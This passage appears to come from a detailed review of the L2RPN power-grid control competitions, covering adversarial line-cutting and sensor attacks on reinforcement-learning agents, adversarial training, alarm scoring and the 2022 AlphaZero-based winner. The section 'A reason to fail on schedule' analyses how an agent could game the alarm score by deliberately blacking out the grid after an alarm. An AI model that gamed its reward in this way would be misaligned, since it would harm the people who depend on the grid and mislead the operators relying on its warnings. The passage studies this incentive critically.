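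Their classification also starts from the moment of failure, which can be misleading. In the three-line corridor described earlier, once the city draws more than 2,500 amperes and line 1 is lost, no split of the load between the surviving lines can save the corridor. An operator who had raised the output of plants on the city's side beforehand would have avoided this. An unrecoverable state may therefore result from poor preparation, and the N-1 rule requires operators to prepare for a loss. Removing every week with such a state from a test would hide the failures of agents that let the grid drift into it, but keeping them all would blame agents for weeks that no preparation could have saved.

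The organisers showcased one of the two weeks in the last group, labelled dec12.1. At six in the morning on 11 December, the opponent cut a very-high-voltage line that supplied much of the consumption in one corner of the grid. The power shifted to smaller lines, overloading several and leaving others with little spare capacity, and consumption kept rising until ten o'clock. Only Baidu's agent survived. Over the four hours it took 20 actions at seven substations, some in combined sequences of three to five.

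Marot and colleagues called some of these sequences superhuman, on the grounds that human operators find it hard to study combinations of more than three actions. They report no trial in which operators attempted the same week, so the word describes only how complicated the sequences were.

The same agent then lost the grid to the next attack, which the organisers thought a human could most probably have handled. This is hard to reconcile with their judgement elsewhere in the paper that dec12.1 was nearly impossible without extra remedies. Perhaps a human could have survived that attack but not the rest of the week, or perhaps the two judgements conflict.

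Baidu's agent coped with a severe outage but not with a milder one, so testers cannot assume, as they might with an experienced operator, that an agent that handles hard cases will also handle easier ones. The worst attack for one agent need not be the worst for another, and neither line loadings nor an engineer's intuition reliably identifies it. The organisers concluded that the agent would be better used to assist a human operator than to control the grid alone.

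### From the validation weeks to the final test

During the main phase, entrants could submit up to 20 agents a day and see how long each survived in every validation scenario. For the final test, the organisers ran each team's last submission once, on different weeks they had chosen by the same method.

UN_aiGridOp, a Colombian team that had won the validation-phase prize for openly shared agents, scored 34.72 in the final test, 10 points lower than in validation. Marot and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. When a team keeps whichever version does best on the same few weeks, some of what it keeps suits only the particular attacks and demand peaks in those weeks, and its score stays inflated until the agent faces a separate test.

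The other leading teams kept their order and had similar scores in both phases, which the organisers took as evidence that 24 weeks were enough. They were enough to identify the winner, but smaller gaps are less certain. Huawei's agent scored 46.89 in the competition and 52.42 when Omnes and colleagues ran it again, a difference about as large as the gap of roughly 5 points between the second team and the fifth. Both phases also used the same opponent and the same ten lines, so an agent that had overfitted to those ten outages would have shown no drop in score.

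### The parallel track on unseen energy mixes

The adaptability track had no opponent. It tested *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions an agent trains in and those it works in. Agents trained on five energy mixes with 10 to 30 percent renewable energy, then faced four unseen mixes with 17, 22, 27 and 32 percent.

Each week with 17 or 22 percent wind and solar power was completed by at least one agent. The seven weeks that no agent completed all had 27 or 32 percent. Only the 32 percent mix lay outside the training range, and only slightly, so unfamiliar conditions cannot be the whole explanation. More wind and solar power also makes the grid harder to run, because large amounts of it have to leave the same area over the same few lines. The organisers report no comparison with agents trained on the test mixes, which would be needed to separate the two effects. Three of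 the seven weeks looked infeasible because they began with many lines already overloaded, and Marot and colleagues recommended screening out such starts in future.

The same three teams won, with Baidu scoring 51.06, Huawei 49.32 and NARI 49.26. Baidu's paper lists these scores at half their value. Huawei's entry here was a simple expert system that simulated an ordered list of 200 topology actions, and it finished less than 2 points behind Baidu's trained network. Baidu had a large lead only in the track with attacks.

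## Training against attacks, and learned attackers against the 2020 winners

The two competitions of 2020 differed mainly in the attacks, so they allow a rough test of whether practice against an opponent makes agents more robust. Omnes and colleagues ran three leading agents from the NeurIPS robustness track and zenghsh3, a leading entry from the earlier WCCI competition, under both sets of conditions. They also ran two baselines.

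| Agent | Built for | Score without attacks | Score with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | NeurIPS (attacks) | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| Huawei | NeurIPS (attacks) | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| NARI | NeurIPS (attacks) | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | WCCI (no attacks) | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Reconnects lines only | Baseline | 25.75 | 10.76 |
| Do-nothing | Baseline | 0 | 0 |

The agent built without an opponent lost two thirds of its score when the attacks began, while Baidu's lost 14 percent. NARI's agent had the highest score without attacks but the lowest of the three NeurIPS agents under attack. Even without attacks it had failed one scenario, but it made up the points by wasting less energy, so the weakness didn't show in its score until the attacks began.

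Omnes and colleagues warn that they could not draw a firm conclusion because they had only one strong agent from the attack-free competition. The agents also used different methods. All three NeurIPS agents beat zenghsh3 even without attacks. Practice under attack may teach better control in general, or these may have been better agents anyway, finished several months later. Separating these explanations would require training the same agent with and without attacks, and Omnes and colleagues did not train any agents.

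### Prepared for an outage, or quick to repair one

Their second experiment measured how ready each agent's grid was for an outage. With the opponent switched off, they simulated the loss of each of the ten attackable lines at every step of the 24 test weeks, before the agent could respond. A line scored S = 1 if its loss caused no overload and S = 0 if it did. They then sorted the lines from worst result to best and added up the scores with falling weights:

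R = Σ wⱼSⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(−λ(j − 1)/(n − 1)),

where n is the number of lines. They chose λ so that the worst fifth of the lines, here two, carried 95 percent of the total weight. This is a strict measure. A grid that could withstand nine of the ten losses would get about 22 percent of the maximum, and one that could withstand eight would get 5 percent.

Baidu's agent was clearly ahead throughout the week. For each of the ten lines, a loss was less likely to cause an overload under Baidu's agent than under the baseline that only reconnects lines. Huawei's and NARI's agents roughly matched that baseline, despite scoring four to five times as many points under attack. Omnes and colleagues think these two agents relied on repairing overloads after an attack, which the experiment did not measure. The steep weights may also give some preparation little credit, since an agent that cut the number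 of dangerous lines from six to two would gain only about 5 percent of the maximum.

The weaker version of the N-1 rule allows an agent to rely on repair, and the competition score does not distinguish an agent that prepares for failures from one that repairs afterward.

### The same agent, trained both ways

Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025), in *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, made the missing comparison between agents trained with and without an opponent, though on a grid of only five substations. They trained three agent designs both ways, five times each. They counted the training steps an agent needed before it could complete a scenario and never fail it again in later checks. The checks contained no attacks.

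All three designs learned faster with an opponent. In most scenarios, one design needed an average of 1.6 million steps without an opponent and about 0.1 million with one. The first average is misleading because one run probably skewed it. Its standard deviation of 2.47 million is consistent with four runs taking about half a million steps each and a fifth never becoming stable, which counted as the maximum of 6 million. A typical run was therefore about four times faster with an opponent. This supports the idea that attacks also teach an agent to run a grid that isn't under attack, probably because they put it in difficult states it would otherwise rarely encounter.

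Training on one set of outages may not carry over to another. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) describes neural networks trained to imitate expert programs on the 14-substation grid, either intact or with one of six lines out. In tests on the same outages, the best type of network chose the expert's action 78.5 percent of the time. With either of two other lines out, it did so 65.1 percent of the time, and a simpler type of network fell from 76.6 to 34.7 percent. Networks trained on those two outages reached 80.7 percent, so the new outages were not harder to learn. These results are a reason to doubt that practice on the ten lines the 2020 opponent attacked carried over to other lines. They are not failure rates, however, because an action that differs from the expert's need not cause a blackout.

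### An attacker that learns

The 2020 opponent was a *fixed attacker*, with the same rules for every agent. A *learned attacker* finds out by trial and error which cuts do the most damage to a particular agent. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, built one and used it on three leading agents from 2020: the KAIST agent that won the WCCI competition, the third-placed WCCI entry (which they call the Nanyang agent) and Baidu's winner from the NeurIPS track. The attacker learned as follows:

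1. The researchers froze the agent, so that it no longer learned.
2. Once every 50 steps, or a little over four hours, the attacker looked at the state of the grid and could disconnect a line.
3. The agent responded, and the attacker received the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Since a blackout reduces the agent's reward to zero, the attacker gained most by causing one early.
4. PPO, the learning method that Huawei's team had used for its agent, made the more damaging cuts more likely in future.

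The attacker could choose from about a sixth of the lines. The researchers had excluded lines whose loss blacked out the grid at once, which no agent could have prevented at that point. In a three-day scenario of 864 steps, the attacker had about 17 chances to strike, or nearly six a day, compared with one a day in the competition. Two fixed attackers followed the same schedule, one picking lines uniformly at random and the other favouring heavily loaded lines.

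The table gives average scores over ten scenarios. A score of zero is the result of doing nothing on a grid without attacks, so a negative score does not mean that the agent would have done better by doing nothing under attack.

| Attacker | KAIST, 14 substations: score (steps survived) | KAIST, 36 substations: score (steps survived) | Baidu, 36 substations: steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 (813) | 41.2 (738) | 864 |
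| Random | 19.0 (343) | −67.6 (55) | 104 |
| Load-weighted | 18.9 (322) | −69.7 (44) | 155 |
| Learned | −15.4 (160) | −80.8 (35) | 7 |

The learned attacker did the most damage in every case and usually needed only one cut to cause a blackout. Baidu's agent lasted 35 minutes on average against it. But random cuts caused most of the damage on the larger grid, where the KAIST agent dropped 109 points under the random attacker and 122 under the learned one. The load-weighted attacker did less harm to Baidu's agent than the random attacker did, which is further evidence that a line's loading is a poor guide to how dangerous losing that line would be.

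The result for Baidu's agent is hard to reconcile with its win in 2020. If it survived for 104 steps with a possible attack every 50, the grid failed after two or three cuts. An agent with a one-in-three chance of failing at each attack would complete only about 6 percent of weeks with seven attacks each, and could hardly have averaged 59 points. The higher frequency of attacks can therefore explain the result only if the cuts came too close together for the grid to recover. Pan and colleagues do not say how long each line stayed out, but if it was four hours, as in the competition, some line would have been out almost all the time.

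An attacker trained on one agent could also harm another. The attacker trained on the KAIST agent lowered the Nanyang agent's score from 2.7 to −64.9, while the attacker trained on the Nanyang agent itself lowered it to −50.6. The first attacker had evidently learned which lines were generally critical to the grid, so hiding an agent's code would offer little protection. The choice of agent to train against still mattered. An attacker trained on a weak baseline agent reduced the Nanyang agent's score only to −6.8 and the KAIST agent's to −23.1. The KAIST agent therefore scored lower under this attacker, although it had been 45 points ahead of the Nanyang agent on a quiet grid.

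### Using the attacker as a trainer

Pan and colleagues then used the attackers to improve the KAIST agent through a form of *adversarial training*. They trained it for 100 rounds without attacks, then for another 100 against one frozen attacker. Starting with attacks made learning difficult. The scores below are for the 36-substation grid, and each row shows a separately trained version of the agent.

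| Attacker used in training | Test: no attacks | Test: random | Test: load-weighted | Test: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | −72.1 | −72.9 | −76.5 |
| Random | 42.2 | −60.2 | −51.4 | −85.7 |
| Load-weighted | 44.9 | −69.3 | −54.9 | −82.8 |
| Learned | 56.3 | −24.1 | −16.3 | −39.0 |

Training against the two fixed attackers helped somewhat against fixed attackers but did not help against the learned one. Training against the learned attacker raised the agent's score in all four tests, and only this version completed every attack-free scenario. Extra training time cannot explain its lead over the versions trained against fixed attackers, because they also had extra training.

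Average survival under the learned attacker rose from 46 steps to 333, which also shows that many of the earlier blackouts were avoidable. But 333 steps is little more than a day, and the test used the same frozen attacker as the training. A new attacker trained against the improved agent might find other weak lines. The researchers left repeated rounds of attack and defence to future work, noting evidence from other fields that such rounds converge slowly and do not make agents more robust.

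Several later tests of newer agents returned to fixed attackers. In *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), the opponent follows a rule that targets highly loaded lines and can act at every step, to imitate a disaster that keeps developing. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, used random cuts on a five-substation grid. They rewarded agents for staying near the original topology and switching rarely, as well as for keeping line loadings low. These agents were 30 percent more successful at preventing grid failure under outages than agents trained on line loading alone. The result suggests that changing the reward can also make an agent more robust, but the study had only two test scenarios, and part of the gain may come from its method, which trains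 several agents and keeps the one that lasts longest.

### Attacks on what the agent sees

An attacker can also leave the lines alone and falsify the measurements that the agent receives. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tried three ways of doing this to a newer Grid2Op agent on the 14-substation grid, over 35 runs of up to four weeks:

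- Random faults blanked or distorted individual readings for about half an hour at a time, as failing sensors might.
- A gradient-based attacker altered readings by up to 10 percent at every step, in whatever direction made the agent's preferred action look worse.
- A learned attacker chose when to strike and how. It could blank up to three readings, replace them with huge numbers, or make changes of up to 10 percent that steered the agent towards a particular action.

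The agent kept more than 90 percent of its normal reward and survival time under the gradient-based attacker and all but the heaviest random faults, but less than 30 percent of both under the learned attacker. The learned attacker changed 53 of the agent's actions per 1,000 steps, compared with 34 for the heaviest random faults, so the damage came largely from which actions it changed and when. The comparison with the gradient-based attacker is less fair because only the learned attacker could replace readings with absurd values, which a real control room might catch.

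Random faults were nearly harmless here, whereas random line cuts were disastrous in Pan and colleagues' tests. One reason is that a false reading leaves the physical grid intact, and the agent can recover once its readings are correct again.

Which attack is worst also depends on what the tester measures. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) compares two ways of corrupting voltage measurements on a local distribution network. One reduced the agent's average reward more, but the other caused substantially more violations of the voltage limits. Testing with an attacker trained to minimise reward could therefore miss the failures that matter most to an operator.

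### A worst case or a likely one

The obvious objection to learned attackers is that they target an agent's weak points, while storms and equipment faults do not. Suppose a grid has 100 lines, and one agent fails if it loses one particular line, while another fails if it loses any one of 20. A learned attacker soon defeats both, so their scores are similar. But if all lines fail equally often, the second agent is 20 times as likely to black out the grid after an outage, and testing with random cuts would show the difference. The scores of Pan and colleagues are even less suitable as estimates of everyday risk because the agents face nearly six attacks a day.

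The objection is valid for the score, but it applies less to the failures that the attacker finds. Once engineers know that losing a certain line at a certain hour blacks out the grid, they can look up how often that line fails. Random testing may never find that combination. If 168 attacks, the number scheduled in the 2020 test, each hit one of 100 lines at random, there is an 18 percent chance that none hits the first agent's fatal line. If losing that line is fatal only during four hours of the day, the chance of missing the problem rises to about 76 percent. Worst cases also matter when the threat is sabotage, because a well-informed attacker would aim for them.

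A learned attacker may not find the worst case. The attacker trained on the Nanyang agent did less damage to that agent than one trained on a different agent, so it had missed more damaging attacks. If an agent survives a learned attacker, the tester knows only that this attacker found no way to defeat it using the lines and schedule it was allowed.

Fixed attackers have the opposite weakness, in that an agent can exploit their rules. In the 2026 challenge, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues prevented most attacks from starting by keeping selected lines disconnected (*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, 2026). They note that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the resulting loss of backup, and they propose attackers with explicit objectives, information and resources. An operator could then judge how plausible each attacker is, which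 a single worst-case score does not allow.

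## The 2021 competition, where agents had to warn before failing

After 2020, the organisers favoured agents that assist a human operator. Such an agent can sometimes fail and still be useful if it warns the operator in time to take over. The 2021 competition, held for the ICAPS planning conference, tested whether agents could give this warning. While operating the grid, an agent could raise an *alarm* to signal low confidence in its actions, naming one of three areas where it predicted trouble.

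The contest attracted 100 participants and offered $13,000 in prizes. It ran from July to October, according to CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021) page. Agents ran the same 36-substation grid as in the 2020 robustness track, and the final test again consisted of 24 weeks. Besides redispatch, agents could now use *curtailment*, which cuts the output of wind and solar plants.

No human operator received the alarms. An alarm had no effect on the simulated grid, and the agent stayed in control after raising it. The alarm score therefore measured whether an agent could predict its own blackouts, not whether an operator could have prevented them.

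### A budget for the operator's attention

An agent that raised an alarm at every step would never miss a blackout, but its operator would soon stop listening. *Learning to run a power network with trust* also describes the opposite danger, in which an operator who is rarely called on loses track of the grid and cannot take over when needed. The organisers limited the number of alarms with an *attention budget*:

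- The budget can never exceed 3.
- Each alarm costs 1, and an agent with less than 1 left cannot raise an alarm.
- The budget recovers by 1.5 per day, so each alarm takes 16 hours to earn back.

An alarm is valid only if the agent raised it between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout. The organisers reasoned that an operator with less than 10 minutes has no time to study the problem, and that a warning more than an hour ahead is too vague. They set the ideal at 35 minutes. If several alarms are valid, the best one counts.

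| Result of the week | Alarm score |
|---|---|
| No blackout | 100 |
| Blackout after a valid alarm | Up to 100, depending on timing; a third less for the wrong area |
| Blackout without a valid alarm | −200 |

The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the operating-cost score carried over from 2020 made up the other 70 percent.

Suppose an agent has a budget of 1.2 at 08:00 on a Tuesday. The opponent has just cut a line, and another line is overloaded. The agent raises an alarm, then relieves the overload with a topology action. The alarm leaves it with a budget of 0.2, too little to raise another until 20:48. At 18:30 the evening peak overloads a different line, and at 19:00 the grid blacks out. The morning alarm came far too early to count, so the alarm score is −200, which takes 60 points off the week's total.

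If the agent had saved its budget, it could have raised an alarm at 18:30, half an hour before the blackout. That alarm would have earned 96 points for naming the right area, adding about 29 to the total, or 64 for naming the wrong one, adding about 19. The morning alarm was still defensible, since the agent had no guarantee that its repair would work.

### The formula behind the timing points

The printed formula differs from the one the organisers seem to have used. Let d be the number of five-minute steps between an alarm and the ideal time. The paper gives the score as

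100 × (1 − |d|/5) × area factor,

where the area factor is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for the wrong one. The scores in its results table instead fit

100 × (1 − (d/5)²) × area factor.

The table below compares the two formulas with the published scores, using an area factor of two thirds.

| Alarm before the blackout | Printed formula | Squared formula | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 40.0 | 56.0 | 56 |
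| 40 minutes | 53.3 | 64.0 | 64 |
| 35 minutes | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 20 minutes | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 15 minutes | 13.3 | 24.0 | 24 |

The *AlarmReward* code in Grid2Op's documentation also uses the squared version. It is a reward for training agents and differs from the competition score in other ways. It halves the points for a wrong area, and it deducts only as many points for an unwarned blackout as a completed week earns, whereas the competition deducted twice as many. A team that trained on this reward would have penalized its agent too lightly for unwarned blackouts.

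Under the squared formula, missing the ideal time by 10 minutes loses the agent 16 points instead of 40. But the score drops sharply at the edge of the window. An alarm 15 minutes before a blackout earns 36 points if the area is right. An alarm exactly 10 minutes before gets no timing points, and the code treats it as if the agent had never raised it. The published results also give −200 for every alarm sent 10 minutes ahead.

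### A less predictable opponent

The organisers set out three principles for designing an opponent. It should not attack so harshly that the contest becomes unrealistic and discourages entrants. It should be unpredictable, so that agents cannot adapt to its patterns. It should also be fair, attacking every entrant with the same aggressiveness.

The 2021 opponent still cut one line at a time, from the same ten lines as in 2020, but the organisers made it harder to predict. It struck about once a day on average, rather than exactly once a day, and each outage lasted between two and eight hours, rather than always four. In the source code of Grid2Op's *GeometricOpponent*, which matches this description, an attack is equally likely at every step between attacks (1 in 240 with the default settings), so the time since the last attack does not help an agent predict the next one.

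Unlike in 2020, the line closest to its limit is always the most likely target. The code ranks the available lines by their current loading and makes the most heavily loaded line four times as likely to be attacked as the least loaded one, with the others in between. With all ten lines in service, their chances range from about 4.5 to 18 percent. Only rank matters, so a line that ranks first is equally likely to be attacked at a loading of 0.60 or 0.95.

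Every entrant faced attacks at the same times and for the same durations, because the code draws these for the whole week in advance. But the code picks the line only when the attack begins, so, as in 2020, two agents could lose different lines, and one loss might be much more dangerous than the other. If one agent completed a week and another did not, that is therefore weak evidence that the first was better.

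The random timing of attacks also made some blackouts almost impossible to warn about. Suppose the grid is so heavily loaded that losing any of the ten lines would cause a blackout within 10 minutes. An alarm raised after the attack would be too late to count, and one raised earlier counts only if the blackout falls within a particular stretch of nine steps. The chance of an attack at the right time is less than 4 percent. Using the entire budget on such alarms would cover little more than an hour of each day. In 2023 the organisers switched to a rule under which agents give alerts about particular attacked lines, as Grid2Op's code shows.

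### What the leading agents' alarms achieved

The top five entries had the same order on both parts of the score:

| Entry | Total | Operating score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The organisers took the results as confirmation that the score gave entrants enough reason to work on their alarms. But the matching order is less informative than it looks, because an agent earns 100 alarm points for every week without a blackout, whether or not it can predict one. An agent that completed 20 of the 24 weeks and never raised an alarm would have an alarm score of 50, almost the same as the winner's. An agent that blacked out the grid every week but always gave a perfect warning would score 100.

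xd_silly built on Baidu's winning agent from 2020. A neural network predicted how actions would change the spare capacity on the lines, which let the agent explore sequences of up to four actions and then simulate the most promising ones. It raised an alarm only if no sequence relieved the overload. Van der Sar and colleagues add that it tried redispatch when topology actions were not enough and, as a last resort, switched lines off.

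SupremaciaChina was an expert system that chose the best single action from a prepared list, without planning ahead. To raise alarms, it used rules that checked for overloads and missing lines, along with a trained model that estimated whether an alarm would be appropriate. The third-placed agent, maze-rl, used a tree search that simulated many possible futures, so it could also use the search to decide when to raise an alarm.

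The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks, and both failed in seven of the same weeks. xd_silly gave a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and SupremaciaChina before four of its eight. A difference of one blackout is too small to show which agent was better at predicting failure.

Most alarms did not precede a blackout. While it kept the grid running, xd_silly raised roughly 80 alarms (0.63 per day) and gave valid warning of five blackouts. SupremaciaChina raised roughly 105 (0.78 per day) and gave valid warning of four. Some of the other alarms may have marked real dangers that the agent then averted, but the score cannot distinguish those from false alarms. *Trustworthy, robust and adaptable AI assistant for grid operations* (Marot, 2022) also reports that xd_silly's alarm budget was below 1, too low to raise an alarm, for 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 10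 percent for SupremaciaChina.

Only one of the nine valid alarms earned full marks for the area. Random guessing among three areas would get about three of the nine right, so the results give no evidence that the agents could predict where a failure would start. In the published training code, an area counts as correct if it contains a line that tripped first, and an alarm that names more than one area gets no credit for location. If the competition used the same rule, some of the other eight alarms may have lost credit for naming several areas rather than for naming the wrong one.

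### Good timing and good luck

In two of the weeks that both agents failed, labelled dec12_2 and jan28_2, they raised their last alarms between 35 and 45 minutes before the blackout. Both had run out of alarm budget and would probably have raised more alarms if they could. The last alarm the budget allowed happened to fall inside the window for a valid alarm. The organisers also considered whether the agents had foreseen the blackouts. These two weeks account for four of the nine valid alarms.

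In another week, jan28_1, SupremaciaChina was less lucky. It used up its alarm budget 75 minutes before the blackout, 15 minutes too early for a valid alarm, and scored −200. It then made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its original topology, and the organisers suspected that it had no plan. xd_silly got through the same evening with four actions. Its blackout came only 95 minutes before the end of the week, and it had enough budget left to raise a valid alarm 20 minutes beforehand.

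In the other six of the seven blackouts without a valid alarm, the agent raised an alarm exactly 10 minutes before the blackout, just too late to count. The simulator allows an overload for only two steps, so an agent that raises an alarm as soon as an attack overloads a line may be only two steps ahead of the cascade. The organisers report that these late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line. To warn in time, an agent would have had to slow the cascade or recognise the danger before the attack.

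In the week labelled feb40_1, xd_silly and SupremaciaChina both raised an alarm at step 20. xd_silly lost the grid at step 22 and scored −200, while SupremaciaChina lasted five minutes longer, until step 23, and scored 24. That one-step difference changed the final average by 2.8 points, more than three times the gap between second and third place.

The published results for individual weeks imply average alarm scores of about 55 and 41 for the two agents, but the leaderboard gives 51.94 and 31.17. The two sets of figures may come from different runs, in which the opponent could have cut different lines. If so, about ten points of SupremaciaChina's alarm score depended on which lines the opponent happened to cut.

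### A reason to fail on schedule

Under the alarm rules, an agent that had raised an alarm could gain points by letting the grid black out at the expected time, an incentive nobody would want in a real control room.

Suppose an agent raises an alarm with the last of its budget at step 1,893, naming the right area. Seven steps later it can let an overload run its course or try to save the grid. The simplified operating score from the 2020 section, with a do-nothing agent that lasts 50 steps, gives these totals for the week:

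| What happens | Operating part (70%) | Alarm part (30%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout at step 1,900, as predicted | 52.7 | 30 | 82.7 |
| The agent completes the week | 56 | 30 | 86 |
| Blackout at step 1,950, with no budget for another alarm | 54.1 | −60 | −5.9 |

If these are the only outcomes, trying to save the grid raises the agent's expected score only when it has a better than 96 percent chance of completing the week. With a 90 percent chance, an agent that maximised its expected score would black out the grid on purpose. The agent would lose more operating points by causing a blackout earlier in the week, so the required chance would be lower then.

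The organisers examined the failures of the two best agents for signs that they had deliberately caused a blackout after an alarm. They found none, which they called reassuring. The training code also gives the lowest possible alarm score to a blackout in which no line has tripped, so an agent could not gain by simply disconnecting a customer, although it could still leave an overload alone until the line tripped.

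The finding is weaker evidence about agents trained directly on the combined score. In xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, one part of the program chose actions to relieve overloads and another decided when to raise an alarm. As the organisers describe them, neither agent had a way to choose an action because it would make an earlier alarm come true. A reinforcement-learning agent trained on the combined score could discover that strategy by trial and error.

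### Why a better agent's failures are harder to predict

After the competition, the organisers tested the same alarm rules on two agents of very different skill, the do-nothing agent and an expert agent that simulated many actions before choosing one. Both ran the same 24 month-long scenarios and failed to complete any, so each had 24 blackouts to predict.

The simpler rule raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The extended rule also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack. If a loss would push another line's loading above a set threshold, and the agent had not raised an alarm recently, it raised one for the affected area.

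| Alarm rule | Do-nothing agent: blackouts with a valid alarm | Expert agent: blackouts with a valid alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Existing outage and overload | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| The same, plus simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The gap in the first row could easily be chance, but the gap in the second is harder to explain that way. The rules were identical, but the do-nothing agent's blackouts were easier to predict, because once one line is out and another is overloaded, a grid that nobody is operating will almost certainly fail.

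Suppose that 90 of every 100 such overloads would lead to a blackout if the agent did nothing. An alarm at every overload would then be right nine times out of ten. If a stronger agent prevents 80 of these blackouts, the same alarm is right only one time in ten. The stronger agent also uses its alarm budget on the 90 overloads that don't cause a blackout, and may have none left for the ten that do. In the organisers' test, agents mostly failed to warn because they had used up their budget or because the grid collapsed suddenly after an attack.

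The effect on the score can be large. With 21 perfectly timed and located alarms and three missed blackouts, the do-nothing agent would have an alarm score of 62.5. The expert agent, with 13 valid alarms, could get at most −37.5, so an operator choosing between them by alarm score would pick the agent that never acts. The do-nothing agent's score would also be higher than the competition winner's, but that comparison is only illustrative because these scenarios were longer than the competition's.

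A much larger study, *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024), found that an agent's skill also affects which kinds of failure remain. The study collected almost 40,000 failures on the 118-substation grid of 2022 by running three agents through 1,662 weeks, ten times each with different random events. One agent did nothing, and the other two combined neural networks with rules. A clustering algorithm sorted the failures into five groups by the state of the grid one step before each failure.

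| | Do-nothing | Two skilled agents |
|---|---|---|
| Total failures | 16,474 | 11,695 and 11,466 |
| Failures marked by disconnected, overloaded lines | 9,225 (56%) | 1,360 and 1,424 (12% each) |
| Failures marked by many changed substations | 1,573 (10%) | 7,191 and 6,676 (61% and 58%) |

The skilled agents avoided most failures of the kind that was most common for the do-nothing agent. Most of their remaining failures occurred after they had regrouped connections at several substations. The regrouping may not have caused these blackouts, because agents change the topology most when the grid is already in trouble. The failure groups are also rough, since a tenth of the do-nothing agent's failures fell in the group named for substation changes, which that agent never makes.

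Lehna and colleagues then trained several models to predict failure from the state of the grid. The best one correctly classified 87 percent of states by whether they led to a failure within 25 minutes. Its predictions were confident one step before a failure, but 25 minutes before, it still gave the grid an average 38 percent chance of surviving. The researchers attribute this to sudden events such as attacks, which can bring down a grid that looked safe shortly before. The identity of the agent in control ranked 17th among the model's most useful inputs, which makes sense if the same grid state can be dangerous under one agent and manageable under another.

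That accuracy would not carry over directly to a competition with an attention budget. Half of the observations in the study came from just before a failure, but such moments are rare in normal operation. A model that wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe steps would produce about 14 false alarms on a quiet day, and the 2021 budget recovers enough in a day for one and a half alarms.

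## The 2022 and 2023 competitions on a larger grid

In 2022 the organisers extended the opponent to the full grid of 118 substations and 186 lines. They also changed the energy mix, so that wind and solar plants supplied about 40 percent of the electricity. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes the task as a test of grid operation in 2050, when France is meant to be carbon neutral. Of the 62 generators, 42 were renewable, and an agent could curtail their output but not raise it.

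Agents could now use seven batteries to relieve overloaded lines. A battery can absorb power on one side of a line or release it on the other, but only until it is full or empty. The operating score worked as in 2020 but added a fixed price for each megawatt-hour that passed through a battery.

Serré and colleagues also published a baseline agent that reconnected lines by rule and used a neural network to control curtailment and batteries. Training it on all 32 years of available scenarios gave worse results than training it on a single difficult week in February, when consumption is high. An agent has little to learn from quiet weeks, which fits the earlier finding that agents learned faster with attacks than without them. The best version scored 22.46 on the validation weeks and 26.80 on the test weeks. A combination of 14 trained networks scored higher on the validation weeks (23.58) but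 lower on the test weeks (24.47).

The 2022 opponent cut one line at a time, at random moments, from a list fixed in advance. The winning team describes it this way in Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022), *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*.

### The winner of 2022

Dorfer and colleagues work at enliteAI, a company in Vienna. They based their agent on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which proposes moves, with a *tree search*, which tries out sequences of moves and follows the promising ones further. On the power grid, a move is a topology action, and the search runs like this:

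1. Starting from the present state of the grid, the search picks the action a with the highest value of Q + c × P × √(ΣN)/(1 + N). Here Q is the average result of the action so far, P is the probability that the network gives it, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and ΣN is the number of tries for all actions in that state. The constant c sets how much the search explores.
2. The simulator applies the action and runs on through safe steps until some line passes 98 percent of its limit or the grid fails. If the grid is still running, this new state becomes a branching point.
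3. The search estimates the value of the new state by assuming that the present reward will continue, and averages the estimate into every earlier state on the path.
4. The search stops once it has found enough actions that lead to a long quiet period, or one that reaches the end of the week.
5. The agent takes the action whose branch survived longest. Training then makes the network more likely to propose that action in similar states.

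Stopping early saved much computing. The team trained the agent with 64 processor cores and one graphics chip, whereas the original AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate games. The team also cut the 72,958 topology actions to the 2,000 that a brute-force search had chosen most often.

Full tree search took an average of 1.7 seconds per step, so the practical version of the agent searches less. When a line passes 98 percent of its capacity, the agent looks separately for a topology action and a redispatch that would each remove the problem. If both work, it uses the topology action, which is cheaper. If neither works, it takes the neural network's five best topology actions, calculates a suitable redispatch for each, and uses the combination that leaves the least overload in simulation.

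Dorfer and colleagues tested several versions on 52 weeks, each with ten different random seeds. The last column adds redispatched and curtailed power.

| Agent | Steps survived | Redispatch and curtailment, average |
|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing | 19.2% | 0 |
| Redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 989 MW |
| Brute-force search of 2,000 topology actions | 61.1% | 0 |
| Network's first choice, without simulation | 50.4% | 0 |
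| Best of the network's top 25, after simulation | 65.3% | 0 |
| Full tree search with knowledge of the future | 76.9% | 0 |
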